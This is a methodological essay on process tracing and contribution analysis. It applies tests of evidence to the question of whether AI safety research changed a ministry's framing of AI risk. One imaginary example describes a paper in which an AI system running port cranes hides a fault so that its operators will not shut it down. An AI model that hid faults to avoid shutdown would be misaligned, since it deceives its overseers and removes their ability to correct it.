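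The links need not occur in this order. A speechwriter can copy a phrase from the slides before anyone in the unit believes it, and officials who have to defend a public position sometimes come to hold it. Influence can also start before publication. Fast Track Impact's *How evidence based theories of change can strengthen research impact on policy* summarises a 2025 evaluation of ten years of work by CREW, a Scottish water research centre. The evaluation found that projects gained influence throughout their life, not only when researchers shared the results. If a safety researcher discussed a draft with the adviser a year before the paper came out, an investigator whose timeline begins with publication might see that the adviser's interest came first and wrongly reject the claim that the research caused it.

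Replacing the chain's abstract links with meetings and exchanges can make it more realistic. Evaluators at the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group recommend describing what happened, exploring how each contribution might have come about, and then dividing the theory into episodes in which particular people interact. They tried process tracing on a similar subject, the dissemination of a major World Bank diagnostic report and its consequences for policy several years later. In the strategy unit, "exposure" would become an account of the May briefing that covers who spoke, which slides they showed, what the officials asked, and what each of them did the following week.

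### Forestry research in the Congo Basin

The evaluation of forestry research mentioned earlier was the work of Delahais and Toulemonde, who published it in 2017 as *Making rigorous causal claims in a real-life context*. The two research centres were CIFOR and CIRAD. Delahais and Toulemonde developed their theory of change through interviews with people involved in the region's forests, and Rogers, in recommending the study to other evaluators, describes its five pathways:

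- Framing: the centres propose concepts that help people understand forest problems, and raise the profile of those problems.
- Data: they supply facts about a country or region that help people find solutions suited to it.
- Solutions: they try out new practices in local projects and offer the results for others to use.
- Capacity: they train people and help them exchange good practice.
- Operationalisation: they provide guidance for forest management plans, and some of the people they train go on to work for timber companies or as consultants.

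The framing pathway is the closest to conceptual safety work, which usually has no equivalent of the trained foresters an evaluator could follow into timber companies, or of the management plans an evaluator could compare with the research's guidance.

Delahais and Toulemonde had no comparison group, so they looked for "signature" processes, meaning traces characteristic of a particular cause, and tried to rule out alternative explanations. They combined contribution analysis with process tracing and realist evaluation, a method for studying how a programme's resources changed people's reasoning in a given setting. They also proposed having experts review the contribution story.

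Accounts of the overall verdict differ. According to Rogers, the article discusses whether some of the contributions could count as necessary. FTA, a forestry research programme in which both centres took part, went further in its *Infographic*, reporting that all of the changes "could not have occurred without the contributions of both institutions".

Taken literally, FTA's statement rules out every other causal package. To support it, an evaluator would have to show that aid donors, national forestry ministries and foreign buyers who wanted certified timber could not have brought about the same changes with help from other experts. That is a lot to establish from interviews and documents, and a programme reporting on its own members has an obvious interest in making the stronger claim. It would be easier to defend the claim that the centres' work was a necessary part of the package that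 actually operated.

The theory of change, with its six links from paper to speech, may also be too simple, and an investigator should expect to add to it. In *Evaluating policy-relevant research*, Belcher, Suryadarma and Halimanjaya reviewed assessments of four research activities, including a contribution analysis of long-term forestry research in the Congo Basin. In all four cases the evaluators had constructed the theory of change after the event, and it was too simple. Belcher and colleagues recommended drawing more on social science about how knowledge spreads and how governments make policy.

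### Stories that fit any outcome

A serious objection to the approach is that an evaluator can tell a contribution story about almost any outcome. If the strategy unit adopts the new frame within a month, the evaluator can say the briefing was persuasive. If it takes two years, they can say the idea was spreading slowly, and if the unit never mentions loss of control, they can say the research may have prevented something worse. Weiss's finding that officials forget where their ideas came from adds to the problem, because the evaluator can use it to explain away a lack of citations.

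Current practice can seem to encourage evaluators to fit the theory to the evidence. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group contrasts contribution analysis with approaches that treat the first theory of change as a hypothesis to test. In contribution analysis, the evaluator moves back and forth between evidence, theory and alternative explanations until the theory has become an "explanation of change". A critic could reply that the final theory fits the evidence because the evaluator kept altering it until it did.

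An investigator may revise a theory in response to evidence, so long as the new version has consequences that the investigator goes on to check. Suppose an email shows that the unit got the safety argument from a journalist and not from the adviser. The investigator may change the route in the theory, but the same email cannot then serve as a test of the new route. If the new route is right, the journalist must have known about the papers before writing to the unit, and the investigator can look for evidence of that. Ton and colleagues' separate phase of theory testing makes sense only if evaluators check their revisions in a similar way.

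Another reply is to examine rival explanations as carefully as the favoured one. In 2012 Lemire, Nielsen and Dybdal proposed a tool for this, the Relevant Explanation Finder, which evaluators use to systematically examine alternative explanations and other influencing factors. In the strategy unit's case, the chatbot, the executives and the foreign summit would each get an entry listing the evidence for and against it, so the investigator could not examine the briefing in detail and dismiss the executives in a sentence. Biggs and colleagues tried a modified version in a study of a primary school health programme. According to Nielsen and Lemire, they found it useful for narrowing down the analysis but wanted simpler criteria. The tool only helps with rival explanations that someone has thought of.

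Evaluators have also begun to publish guidance on doing this work well. *Quality of Evidence Rubrics*, a 2023 guide, gives eight criteria for judging how well evidence supports a causal claim about a single case. TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing*, written for evaluators in British higher education, recommends collecting evidence from several sources and comparing the findings. Dart's *Assessing research contribution claims* offers researchers with little time or money a minimum check, the "what else test", in which they consider what other factors could have caused a change in policy.

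It is unclear how much of this evaluators do in practice. Nielsen and Lemire reviewed publications on the method up to 2023 and proposed quality standards, including that evaluators should test rival explanations transparently and justify which links they examine. They also repeated a colleague's suspicion that some evaluations are contribution analyses in name only. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group checked its own evaluations and found that they used the method too little or inconsistently.

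Checklists and tables make a contribution story easier to criticise, but an evaluator can complete them all without saying what result would have counted against the story. Befani and Mayne's proposal addresses this problem more directly.

### Putting tests inside the story

Befani and Mayne carry out Mayne's first four steps as usual and use process-tracing tests in the last two. In their hypothetical example, girls in one region do badly at school, and an organisation trains teachers to take girls' education seriously and treat girls fairly in class. Two years later the girls' average test scores have risen. But a local garment factory that employed many of them has also closed, which may have given them more time to study.

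The evaluator first tries to eliminate explanations with hoop tests, which a true explanation should pass. If the training worked, many teachers must have received it, and the girls' opinions of their teachers must range from neutral to positive. Favourable opinions are weak evidence, because girls may be afraid to criticise a teacher, but widespread complaints would make it unlikely that the teachers caused the improvement. If the closure of the factory was responsible, the factory must have employed many girls, and they must have gained free time instead of finding other jobs or doing more housework. The evaluator normally drops an explanation that fails at this stage, even if the organisation was hoping for it.

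The evaluator then applies smoking-gun tests, which a false explanation would rarely pass, to the remaining explanations. For the training, the evaluator checks whether the teachers valued it and then changed their lessons in the ways it had recommended. The evaluator also checks whether the girls can connect their new interest in learning to particular changes in the lessons, and whether parents and school administrators mention better teaching when asked why scores rose, even if the interviewer words the question to make that answer less likely.

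Each observation could have another cause, but Befani and Mayne argue that the whole sequence would be hard to explain without the training. They rely on the rule that the probabilities of independent events multiply. If each of four independent observations had a one-in-two chance of occurring without the training, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. A detailed theory is therefore more convincing than a vague one when the evidence supports it.

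The evaluator then tests the factory explanation in the same way, and in the example it also passes. The girls did as much housework as before, but they had their afternoons free and some used the time to study. This doesn't weaken the case for the training, since both can have contributed.

Last, the evaluator works out how the causes fit together. The trained teachers had added a module on the opportunities education creates, and the girls needed extra time to absorb it. They had that time only because the factory had closed, so the training and the closure belong to one causal package. A publicity campaign for girls' education might have raised scores independently. If its effect was large, the evaluator would be less confident that the training was important.

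The chatbot may have affected the strategy unit as the factory's closure affected the girls, by making officials pay attention to an argument they would otherwise have set aside. The hoop tests would include whether the adviser presented the papers' argument in May and whether the drafts changed afterwards. For a smoking gun, the investigator might look for an unusual scenario from the papers that appears in the slides, then in an official's notes, and then in the unit's draft.

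Multiplying the probabilities is less reliable for the ministry than for the schools, because its events may not be independent. A minister who is already worried about AI might hire the adviser, send the unit to the briefing and order a new strategy. These events would then tend to occur together whether or not the papers persuaded anyone, so the chance of four such events without any influence from the research could be much nearer to one in two than to one in sixteen. Traces of the papers' content are less vulnerable to this problem, because the minister's worry would explain the briefing but not why the draft repeats a scenario found only in the papers.

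Befani and Mayne end by testing the complete theory against all the alternatives. If it passes, they declare it the clear winner because no plausible factors remain untested. This requires a complete list of rival explanations, which an investigator can rarely be sure of having. Befani and Mayne accept that many evaluations will have to stop earlier, with some rivals untested. The evaluator can then have some degree of confidence that the work contributed, but cannot conclude that the theory best explains the outcome.

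## The four tests of evidence

The hoop and smoking-gun tests in Befani and Mayne's example belong to a set of four that Van Evera named in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). He was explaining why some evidence settles an argument and other evidence barely affects it. He thought this depended on whether the evidence must exist if the explanation is true, and whether it would exist if the explanation were false.

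### Two questions about a clue

Van Evera called a prediction certain if it is unequivocal, so that the explanation fails when the prediction does. He called it unique if no other known explanation makes the same prediction. A prediction can be both, only certain, only unique, or neither, and each combination gives a different test.

A hoop test checks for a clue that must be present if the explanation is true but could easily be present even if it is false. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but his being there is only weak evidence of guilt because many other people were there too.

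A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would hardly ever exist unless the explanation were true, but that may be missing even if it is true. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting is almost certainly guilty, but most murderers aren't caught that way.

In a doubly decisive test, the researcher looks for a clue that must exist if the explanation is true and would not exist otherwise. If a bank's security camera records the robbers' faces, the film can show that a suspect is guilty or that he is innocent.

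In a straw-in-the-wind test, the clue might be missing even if the explanation is true and might be present even if it is false. For example, if Hitler ordered the Holocaust, historians would probably expect to find a written order. They have not found one but still agree that he gave the order. Van Evera regretted that most predictions in political science are of this kind.

The table is adapted from Collier's version, which adds the effect on rival explanations.

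| Test | Must the clue be there if the explanation is true? | Would it be there if the explanation were false? | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | Quite possibly | Supports the explanation slightly; weakens rivals slightly | Weakens the explanation slightly; strengthens rivals slightly |
| Hoop | Yes | Quite possibly | Keeps the explanation alive; weakens rivals somewhat | Eliminates the explanation; strengthens rivals somewhat |
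| Smoking gun | No | Hardly ever | Confirms the explanation; weakens rivals substantially | Weakens the explanation somewhat; strengthens rivals somewhat |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Hardly ever | Confirms the explanation; eliminates rivals | Eliminates the explanation; strengthens rivals substantially |

A test of one explanation strengthens or weakens its rivals only if just one explanation can be true. If the safety papers and the chatbot both helped to change the strategy unit's frame, testing one explanation does not strengthen or weaken the other.

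Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead. The main suspect is Fitzroy Simpson, who had been hanging around the stable for inside information. On the night of the disappearance, someone drugged the stable boy with opium and used a curry to hide the taste. Only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for the curry, so it is smoking-gun evidence for the theory that the plot began there. Simpson fails a hoop test because he couldn't have arranged for the curry. The stable dog's silence is a straw in the wind because it suggests that the night visitor was someone the dog knew, possibly Straker, but doesn't show that he took the horse.

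Holmes also rules out suicide, because Straker could not have struck himself such a blow. That leaves the horse, which kicked Straker when he tried to injure it. The direct evidence against the horse is mostly straw-in-the-wind evidence, but Collier thinks that, together with the elimination of the other suspects, it amounts to a doubly decisive test. Elimination works here because the stable is isolated and a detective can list every suspect. An investigator studying a ministry can rarely list everything that might have changed officials' views.

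### Tests for the claim about safety research

The claim was that three papers helped change how the strategy unit framed AI risk, through an adviser's briefing in May. To test the claim, an investigator needs predictions that do more than repeat it. The prediction "we should see the papers influencing the unit" only repeats it. Van Evera gives a similar example of an empty prediction, that if democracy causes peace, we should observe democracy causing peace.

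The tests below are illustrations that use imaginary documents. Suppose one of the papers describes an AI system that runs the cranes at a port. The system hides a fault because its operators would shut it down if they knew. The paper also makes a small mistake about how many cranes the port has.

- Hoop test for a source: at least one of the papers was circulating outside the ministry before the unit's drafts began to change.
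- Hoop test for exposure: an official who drafted the strategy, or an adviser close to one, had met the papers' argument by then.
- Smoking-gun test for the text: an internal draft, dated after the briefing in May and before the chatbot's release in September, repeats the port scenario, including the wrong number of cranes.
- Smoking-gun test for the reasoning: in the minutes of a closed meeting, a colleague suggests that operators could simply report faults after a system's release. The head of the unit replies that a system could hide its faults, as in the port scenario, so testing has to come first.
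- Straw-in-the-wind test: the published strategy cites one of the papers in a footnote.
- Doubly decisive test: the ministry makes its staff record the source of every change to a draft as they make it, and a complete and reliable log survives. The investigator looks up who or what supplied the first paragraph on loss of control.

In *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas* (2013), Jacobs sets two hoop tests. The idea must have an earlier outside source, and it must have been available to the people who decided. For the first, he cites Peter Hall's study of Britain's turn to monetarism, which showed that before British policy changed, monetarist ideas were well established among American economists and right-of-centre British think tanks and journalists had taken them up. For the second, he cites Erik Bleich's study of race policy, in which an influential group of Labour politicians had encountered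 a new way of understanding racism by visiting North America and studying American and Canadian policy. The source must also be prominent and credible enough to have mattered, so an unread thesis in a university library would not qualify.

The claim could be true without either smoking gun, since the unit could have accepted the papers' argument and never mentioned cranes. A draft that copies the scenario shows that the paper's text reached the unit, but the drafter may have copied it only because it was vivid. The minutes are better evidence that the argument affected a decision, because they show the head of the unit using the argument to reject an easier remedy.

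Jacobs describes a study with evidence of this second sort. Yuen Foong Khong examined private correspondence and minutes from the American government during the Vietnam War, and found officials repeatedly reasoning from the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and from the Korean War. Khong's theory predicted both that officials would use such analogies and that they would ignore or discount information that did not fit them. Jacobs thinks such detailed predictions make the test harder, since a rival explanation is less likely to make them too. Even in private, though, officials may choose an argument because it will persuade their colleagues.

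The footnote is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, because officials can absorb research without citing it and cite research that did not sway them. Few ministries are likely to keep the log that the doubly decisive test needs, and BetterEvaluation warns in its guide to process tracing that evaluators rarely have such evidence. Even a perfect log would show only where the paragraph came from, not why the unit's senior officials kept it.

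### Hard hoops and easy smoking guns

Van Evera thought that passing a hoop test left an explanation "in limbo". Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, argued that passing can support an explanation if the test was hard to pass. Failing even an easy test eliminates the explanation. A hoop test is harder to pass when the condition it requires is less common, and it is trivial when that condition is nearly always present.

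One of Mahoney's examples is Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen's claim that women in the Indian state of Kerala had relatively high status. If so, they should have done well on measures such as literacy and life expectancy. They did, and because this was unusual for a state in such a poor country, Mahoney counts it as substantial support for the claim.

By the same reasoning, the exposure test for the strategy unit is almost worthless if every newspaper that spring was writing about losing control of AI, because any official would have come across the idea. It would be stronger evidence if the people drafting the strategy had come across the port scenario, which few civil servants knew. But a hoop test that required this would reject a true explanation if a different part of the paper had persuaded them.

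A smoking gun is convincing if the clue could hardly exist without the event it is meant to prove. Mahoney's simplest example is the hundreds of thousands of records of Abraham Lincoln's life, which would be hard to explain if he had never lived. The high rate of illness that people in Kerala report is less convincing. Drèze and Sen doubted that it proved people there were really sicker, because such reports also depend on how people perceive and talk about illness. An official's statement that a paper changed her mind has a similar weakness.

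Mahoney also noticed that when a smoking gun is easy to find, failing to find it counts against the explanation. Severe undernutrition would have confirmed that people in Kerala ate too little. It was common in the rest of India but comparatively rare in Kerala, which was strong evidence that people there ate enough. In the ministry, a margin note crediting the adviser's slides would be a smoking gun. If the unit's drafters usually wrote such notes, their absence from the new paragraphs would weaken the claim more than it would in a ministry where nobody wrote them.

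These judgments depend on knowledge from outside the case. Mahoney describes process tracing as combining facts about a case with generalisations that the investigator already has. Searching a draft for the port scenario works as a test only if two people seldom independently invent the same detailed story with the same mistake. An investigator could read every file in the unit without learning whether that is true. If the story in both the paper and the draft came from an engineering textbook, the match would not show that the paper influenced the draft.

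According to Mahoney, mistakes in these generalisations can ruin an inference, and when a generalisation is true only most of the time, a hoop or smoking-gun test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test. The safest generalisations may be platitudes, such as that nobody can borrow an idea they have never encountered. Safe generalisations are easiest to find for events close together in time, so it is better to test the short step from the slides to the next draft than the long one from a paper to a minister's speech two years later.

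An investigator can also combine generalisations along a chain. Barrington Moore argued that the enclosure movement, which broke up England's smallholding villages between 1760 and 1832, was necessary for parliamentary democracy there. He compared England with countries such as Germany, Russia and India, and concluded that democracy could not develop in that period where a powerful traditional peasantry survived. He then used English history to argue that the peasantry would have survived without the enclosures. Mahoney sets out the logic:

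> no enclosures → the traditional peasantry survives → no parliamentary democracy

If both steps hold, the enclosures were necessary for democracy, so Mahoney treats the argument as a smoking-gun test. For the strategy unit, the equivalent argument would be that without the papers there would have been no slides, and without the slides there would have been no new frame. The investigator might be able to use the adviser's notes to establish that the slides could not have existed without the papers. Showing that the unit could not have changed its frame without the slides is much harder, because an executive might have presented the same argument a month later. Moore could at least support his general step by comparing several countries, but the investigator has no similar set of ministries to compare.

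### Unique predictions and contradictory ones

The political scientist Ingo Rohlfing has objected to the standard view that passing a doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. A prediction is unique if no rival explanation makes it, but a rival may make no prediction about the clue at all. In that case, finding the clue does not count against the rival.

Rohlfing's main example is Daniel Ziblatt's study of electoral fraud in nineteenth-century Germany. Ziblatt expected more fraud where a few people owned most of the land. He considered several ways landowners could have caused it, including taking control of the local administration that ran the elections and threatening people who depended on them. Only the first explanation predicts that landowners would hold the chief administrative post and use it to manipulate the vote. But a landowner could have done both,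 so Ziblatt had to look for evidence of each separately.

Some theories do contradict each other. Rohlfing contrasts Ziblatt's study with one by Joseph Grieco on how states carried out trade rules negotiated in the 1970s. One theory held that states care about gaining more than their partners, and the other that they are content with any gain of their own. Rohlfing treats these as incompatible, so evidence that confirms one also refutes the other. He proposes adding a third question to Van Evera's two, which asks whether the explanations make predictions that cannot both be true.

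The objection is good, but it applies better to Collier's table than to Van Evera's original test. In his definition, Van Evera wrote only that passing strongly corroborates an explanation and that failing destroys it, not that passing eliminates every rival. Mahoney also noted that an investigator who wants to use one clue as evidence for and against several explanations has to run a separate test for each, usually with a different generalisation.

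The imaginary drafting log shows why the third question matters. The log would show whether the first paragraph on loss of control came from the adviser's slides or from an executive's letter, but the investigator would need separate evidence on whether the executive later persuaded the minister to approve the paragraph, and whether the unit would have dropped it without the chatbot. Either could be true whichever source the log identified.

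### Three common errors

Passing a hoop test does not prove an explanation, even when several events occur in the right order. Suppose the adviser read the papers in March and briefed the unit in May, and the drafts changed in June. The explanation that the papers influenced the drafts passes the test of timing, but so does the explanation that an executive influenced them by telephoning the unit in April. In Johnston's study of Chinese arms control, the explanation based on new ideas passed its hoop test because there had been contact with Western experts, but Johnston still rejected it on other evidence. Mahoney thinks, however, that passing several hard hoop tests can support an explanation almost as strongly as passing a smoking-gun test.

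Investigators can also go wrong by treating a missing smoking gun as a refutation. If the port scenario never appears in the unit's drafts, the claim about the papers becomes a little less likely. How much less depends on whether the papers' influence would probably have left such a trace. Van Evera describes a dispute about whether a conspiracy would have left records. Some historians believe that American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 so that they could seize the Philippines. Others reply that the leaders' diaries, private letters and official archives don't mention a conspiracy. The first group answers that good conspirators would have left no records.

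The absence of evidence is sometimes decisive. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* repeats Bennett and Checkel's example of feeling in your pocket for change and finding none, which is strong evidence that there isn't any. A ministry's archive is seldom so easy to search. Jacobs suggests asking whether records survive from the meetings where officials would have raised the idea, how complete those records are, and whether the officials had a reason to mention it. If they had strong reason to mention the port scenario in a meeting with a full transcript, its absence is closer to a failed hoop test than to a failed smoking-gun test.

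A test can also be unfair, because a valid theory may fail it if an opposing force hides the effect, as Van Evera pointed out. If the minister had forbidden any mention of loss of control in published papers, an investigator who searched only those papers would wrongly conclude that the unit had ignored the research.

The third error is to invent a test after seeing the evidence and then present the result as a successful prediction. Suppose an investigator notices a sentence about shipping in the unit's strategy, remembers the port scenario, and declares the match a smoking gun. If the sentence had been about hospitals, he might have found a hospital in one of the other papers. Three papers and several hundred pages of drafts will share some details by chance. The investigator has treated the match as rare without counting the other matches that he would have accepted.

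Banning investigators from testing a theory on the evidence that inspired it would be too strict. Van Evera rejected such a rule, arguing that investigators nearly always know something about their evidence beforehand and that enforcement would require something like a central registry of where every scholar's ideas came from. He preferred to rely on high standards of honesty. Mahoney compared the investigator to a detective who stumbles on a decisive clue. An email in which a drafter explains that she took a paragraph from one of the papers would be just as convincing if nobody had been looking for it.

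Van Evera's trust in honesty seems optimistic, since an honest person can still give too much weight to a coincidence. Mahoney's advice to look for different evidence from the same case is more practical. The investigator who noticed the sentence about shipping could check whether its drafter had attended the briefing, or whether earlier versions of the sentence were closer to the paper. TASO, again drawing on Bennett and Checkel, adds that the more an investigator changes an explanation to fit awkward evidence, the more they need new predictions to test.

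### Why real clues are matters of degree

Few clues fit neatly into one of the four tests. Van Evera wrote that certainty and uniqueness run along a scale, and Collier warned readers not to take his table too rigidly. In "Silver Blaze", Straker was carrying an unusual surgical knife when he died. Collier says the knife is a smoking gun for the theory that Straker meant to harm the horse if it is so strange that nobody would carry it for an innocent purpose, but only a straw in the wind if it is a bit odd. Which test applies depends on what the investigator already knows about knives and horse trainers.

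Historians have had the same difficulty with a meeting between Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military leaders on 8 December 1912, which scholars uncovered only in the 1960s. One school took the Kaiser's warlike talk as a sign that the German elite was plotting a major war. Critics replied that he often vented by saying things he did not mean. The value of the evidence therefore depends on how often he talked like that without planning anything. The meeting is close to a smoking gun if he did it once in his life, but very weak evidence if he did it every month.

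A draft from the strategy unit could likewise fall anywhere on the scale. One that repeats the whole port scenario, with the wrong number of cranes, would be close to a smoking gun. A passing reference to cranes would be a straw in the wind. A draft in which an unspecified AI system hides a fault from its operators would be somewhere in between, because a thoughtful official could have thought of that alone. Van Evera therefore recommended that authors discuss how certain and how unique each prediction is. Collier noted in his 2019 addendum that later methodologists replaced the yes-or-no questions with continuous scales. An investigator can then estimate how much more probable the draft is if the papers influenced the unit than if they did not.

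## Collecting the evidence and allowing for bias

A match between a draft and a paper means little if the investigator compared the draft only with that paper. Someone who has just read the three safety papers will recognise their phrases throughout the ministry's files, but will miss phrases from a company's submission they have not read. Reading the documents in a different order can reduce this bias.

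### A timeline of the officials first

It is best to read the officials' documents before the research. The investigator collects every dated document in which the strategy unit discussed AI and records, in the unit's own words, the danger, cause, responsible party and remedy that each one describes. Each entry needs the date of writing as well as the date of publication, because officials who published a strategy in March may have settled its wording in December.

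The parts of a frame may change at different times. Suppose loss of control first appears as a danger in June, the blame moves to developers in October, and testing before release appears as a remedy in January. The adviser's briefing in May could explain the first change, but if its slides didn't mention testing, the remedy probably came from somewhere else. An investigator who had started with the papers might have treated all three changes as one.

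Building the timeline first also makes it easier to follow Mahoney's advice to test an explanation on evidence other than what suggested it. Schwarz warns in *Confirmation Bias in Probabilistic Process Tracing* that researchers who form and test an explanation with the same data count it twice and become overconfident. For the ministry, the investigator could form hypotheses from the published papers and save the internal drafts for testing them.

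Most people who study the influence of safety research have already read it, so they can't code the documents blind. They can ask a colleague who hasn't read it to do the coding, and write down beforehand which changes they expect to find and when.

After finishing the timeline, the investigator traces backwards from the changed frame to find out who wrote the first paragraph on loss of control, what that person had received in the weeks before, and where each item came from. The investigator then traces forwards from the papers to find out who received them, who passed them on, and what the recipients did next. The forward trace should include people who ignored the papers, since they show how easily the argument could fail to persuade.

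Tracing forwards makes many later events look like effects of the papers. Tracing backwards tends to stop at the last person who worked on the text, and so credits a drafter or an executive who was repeating someone else. If both trails reach the adviser's slides, the investigator has a plausible route from the papers to the unit. If the backward trail leads to an executive's letter and the forward trail ends in the adviser's inbox, the papers probably mattered little, unless the executive had read them.

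Evidence of every step in a sequence may still not show that one step caused the next. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo (2024), in *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, discuss Kristin Bakke's study of the Chechen wars, which argued that foreign fighters had taught local ones more radical tactics. Bakke showed that the foreigners set up training camps and taught these tactics there, and that the locals changed their tactics afterwards. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo still wanted evidence that the teaching had convinced the local fighters. For the strategy unit, the equivalent would be evidence that the officials at the briefing believed what they heard.

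### What each source can show

| Source | What it can show | Who had a reason to shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Successive drafts | When a claim entered or left the text, and sometimes who changed it | Drafters who expect the public to see the file, or who settle awkward points by telephone |
| Briefing notes | What officials told a minister, and on what authority | Authors who know what the minister wants to hear |
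| Meeting registers | Who met whom, and when | Departments, which can describe a meeting as "to discuss AI" |
| Freedom-of-information releases | Emails and drafts that nobody wrote for publication | Officials who decide what to withhold, and requesters who decide what to ask for |
| Consultation responses | Which arguments companies and researchers had put to the government by a given date | Respondents, who choose the argument that suits them |
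| Staff moves | A route by which an idea could have travelled | Ministers who hire people they already agree with |
| Interviews | Motives, doubts and informal contacts that nobody wrote down | Interviewees, who know how the story ended |
| Memoirs | Private opinions and quarrels | Authors who would like to have seen the danger early |

Drafts are usually the most useful of these for the strategy unit because an investigator can use them to date a change to within days, but they rarely explain why it happened. An interview might, but an official's memory of which month she changed her mind is unreliable unless a document supports it. Drafts and an interview together are more useful than two more interviews would be.

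Registers miss a lot of informal contact. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo describe research by Olga Löblová on how networks of experts influence policy. When she interviewed experts and decision-makers, she learned of dinner parties and informal meetings where the experts had tried to win officials' attention. Her written sources had not recorded these. An investigator who relied on a register might therefore conclude that only companies had access to the ministry, even though researchers had met officials over dinner.

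Freedom-of-information requests can introduce the investigator's own bias. If a request asks for every email that names one of the papers' authors, the resulting file will make that author seem more prominent than they were. It is safer to request everything the unit wrote or received about AI risk between two dates, although officials may refuse a broad request as too much work. Some of the best evidence will come only from people who choose to share it. Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, notes that evaluators sometimes have to build trust before people will hand over documents, but the people who trust the investigator may also be the ones who want the research to look influential.

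Several sources can all come from one witness, for example when a former adviser gives an interview, writes a memoir and briefs a journalist.

### Who gains from which story

Researchers and their funders both benefit when the research is seen as influential. They may also sincerely overestimate its influence, because they remember the meetings they attended and know little about other meetings. Their records are still good evidence of what they sent, to whom and when, but poor evidence of what changed an official's mind.

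Officials have reasons both to understate and to overstate the influence of research. A civil servant might say that the unit reached its own view in order to seem independent, or mention a famous book to seem well read, even if he read it only after the strategy was published. Companies gain from presenting their interests as science. A large developer might cite a paper on loss of control to argue for licences that its smaller competitors couldn't afford. The citation shows that the company knew of the paper, but not that the paper influenced its position.

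Testimony is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests. Tasha Fairfield studied a 2005 Chilean reform that abolished a regressive tax subsidy. She suspected that the government had pressured the right-wing opposition into accepting the reform by appealing to fairness during a presidential race. A right-wing deputy told her that his side could have blocked the reform but reluctantly accepted it to avoid harming its candidates. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo point out that he would have been very unlikely to say so if the appeal had played no role. Similarly, a company lobbyist who complains that officials kept quoting a safety paper at her is a better witness to the paper's influence than its author is.

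Investigators' own preferences can also lead to errors. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, describes three kinds, using the example of an organisation whose report may have influenced another institution's strategy. Evaluators can search unevenly, by examining the institution's contacts with that organisation more closely than its contacts with other think tanks. They can forget a rival report with similar content. They can also analyse evidence too leniently, for instance by accepting an official's word that the report was influential without asking whether the official is a friend of its authors.

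To guard against the first error, Befani recommends looking as hard for hoop-test evidence, whose absence would seriously weaken the claim, as for smoking guns. A log of all searches, including those that found nothing, lets readers check whether the investigator looked for both.

### Asking before naming the research

Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo found that 114 of 183 process-tracing articles published in five leading journals between 2013 and 2023 used interviews. They think that researchers worry too much about how many people they interview and too little about whether those people could know the answer. Senior people don't always know. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the Cuban missile crisis, couldn't have described from experience how Moscow decided to send the missiles, because he learned of them only after the Americans had discovered them. In a ministry,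 the junior official who drafted a document may be more useful to interview than the minister.

They also suggest interviewing people in the order of the causal chain. Oliver Kaplan, who studied how Colombian villages protected themselves from armed groups, interviewed the villagers before the former fighters, so he knew what the villagers had done and could notice when a fighter left something out. For the strategy unit, this would mean interviewing the adviser before the officials. The adviser's version could bias every later interview, so it would be sensible to interview someone involved in a rival explanation, such as a company's lobbyist, at the same stage.

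The best model for the interviews comes from Gonzalez-Ocantos's research on Latin American judges who began to convict soldiers and officials for past human rights crimes. He suspected that campaigning organisations had changed the judges' minds by teaching them international law. This resembles the AI case because outsiders supplied an argument to officials who had reasons to deny needing one.

He began by asking a judge what the main obstacles to such cases had been in the 1990s. An answer that mentioned only politics would have favoured a rival explanation. In the second question, he raised the lack of legal training and mentioned that other judges had admitted to it. In the third, he asked, "How did you become persuaded of the validity and viability of these arguments?" He did not name the organisation whose seminars the judge had attended until the fourth question. The judge answered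 the first question by describing the lack of legal arguments and the organisations that had supplied them. Because nobody had suggested this answer, it was much stronger evidence than agreement with the fourth question would have been.

An interview with a member of the strategy unit could follow a similar order:

1. At the start of that year, what did you think the main risks of AI were?
2. Did your view change? If so, when, and what changed it?
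3. Where did you first meet the idea that developers might lose control of a system, and what made you take it seriously or doubt it?
4. How much did each of these matter to you: trying the chatbot, talking to companies, pressure from other governments, briefings from advisers, press coverage?
5. Here is the paragraph from the June draft. Do you remember where it came from?
6. Did you know of these three papers at the time? What did you think of them?

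The third question mentions loss of control, so the interviewer should skip it if the official has already raised the subject. Asking for help with "a study of the impact of AI safety research" in the invitation email reveals the sixth question before the interview begins.

The fourth question is needed because people may not mention something simply because nobody asked. Masullo had this problem when he studied Colombian villages that refused to cooperate with armed groups. Earlier work had suggested that a single shocking event set off such refusals, but most of the villagers he interviewed did not mention one. He hadn't asked about this, so he went back with questions about particular events. The villagers still didn't consider them part of their decision, and these answers gave him the good evidence against the idea that his first interviews had not. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo add that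 a leading question can be useful for testing a rival explanation. An official's denial that the chatbot mattered is more convincing if the interviewer's question encouraged her to say that it did.

An official who doesn't mention the papers in answer to the second question may still have been influenced by them, since Weiss's officials often couldn't remember where their ideas came from. If she still can't recall the papers after seeing her own annotated copy, that is better evidence of a poor memory than of a lack of influence.

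### When matching text is evidence

An investigator who uses matching text as evidence treats the details of an outcome as traces of its cause. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang, 2026) defends this reasoning as a partial solution to the problem of showing that one event in a case caused another. The reasoning works only with suitable background assumptions. In the port scenario, the assumption is that two people seldom invent the same details independently.

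Befani gives rough figures for an example in which one organisation's report may have influenced another's strategy. If it did, there is a 95% chance that the two agree in broad terms, but there is a 50% chance that they agree even without influence. A large amount of identical text has only a 50% chance of appearing if there was influence, but a 5% chance if there wasn't. These figures are one expert's illustrative guesses, not measured rates, but they show why general agreement is weak evidence of influence. Befani also counts strong differences in content as evidence against influence. Investigators who search only for matches will overlook these differences.

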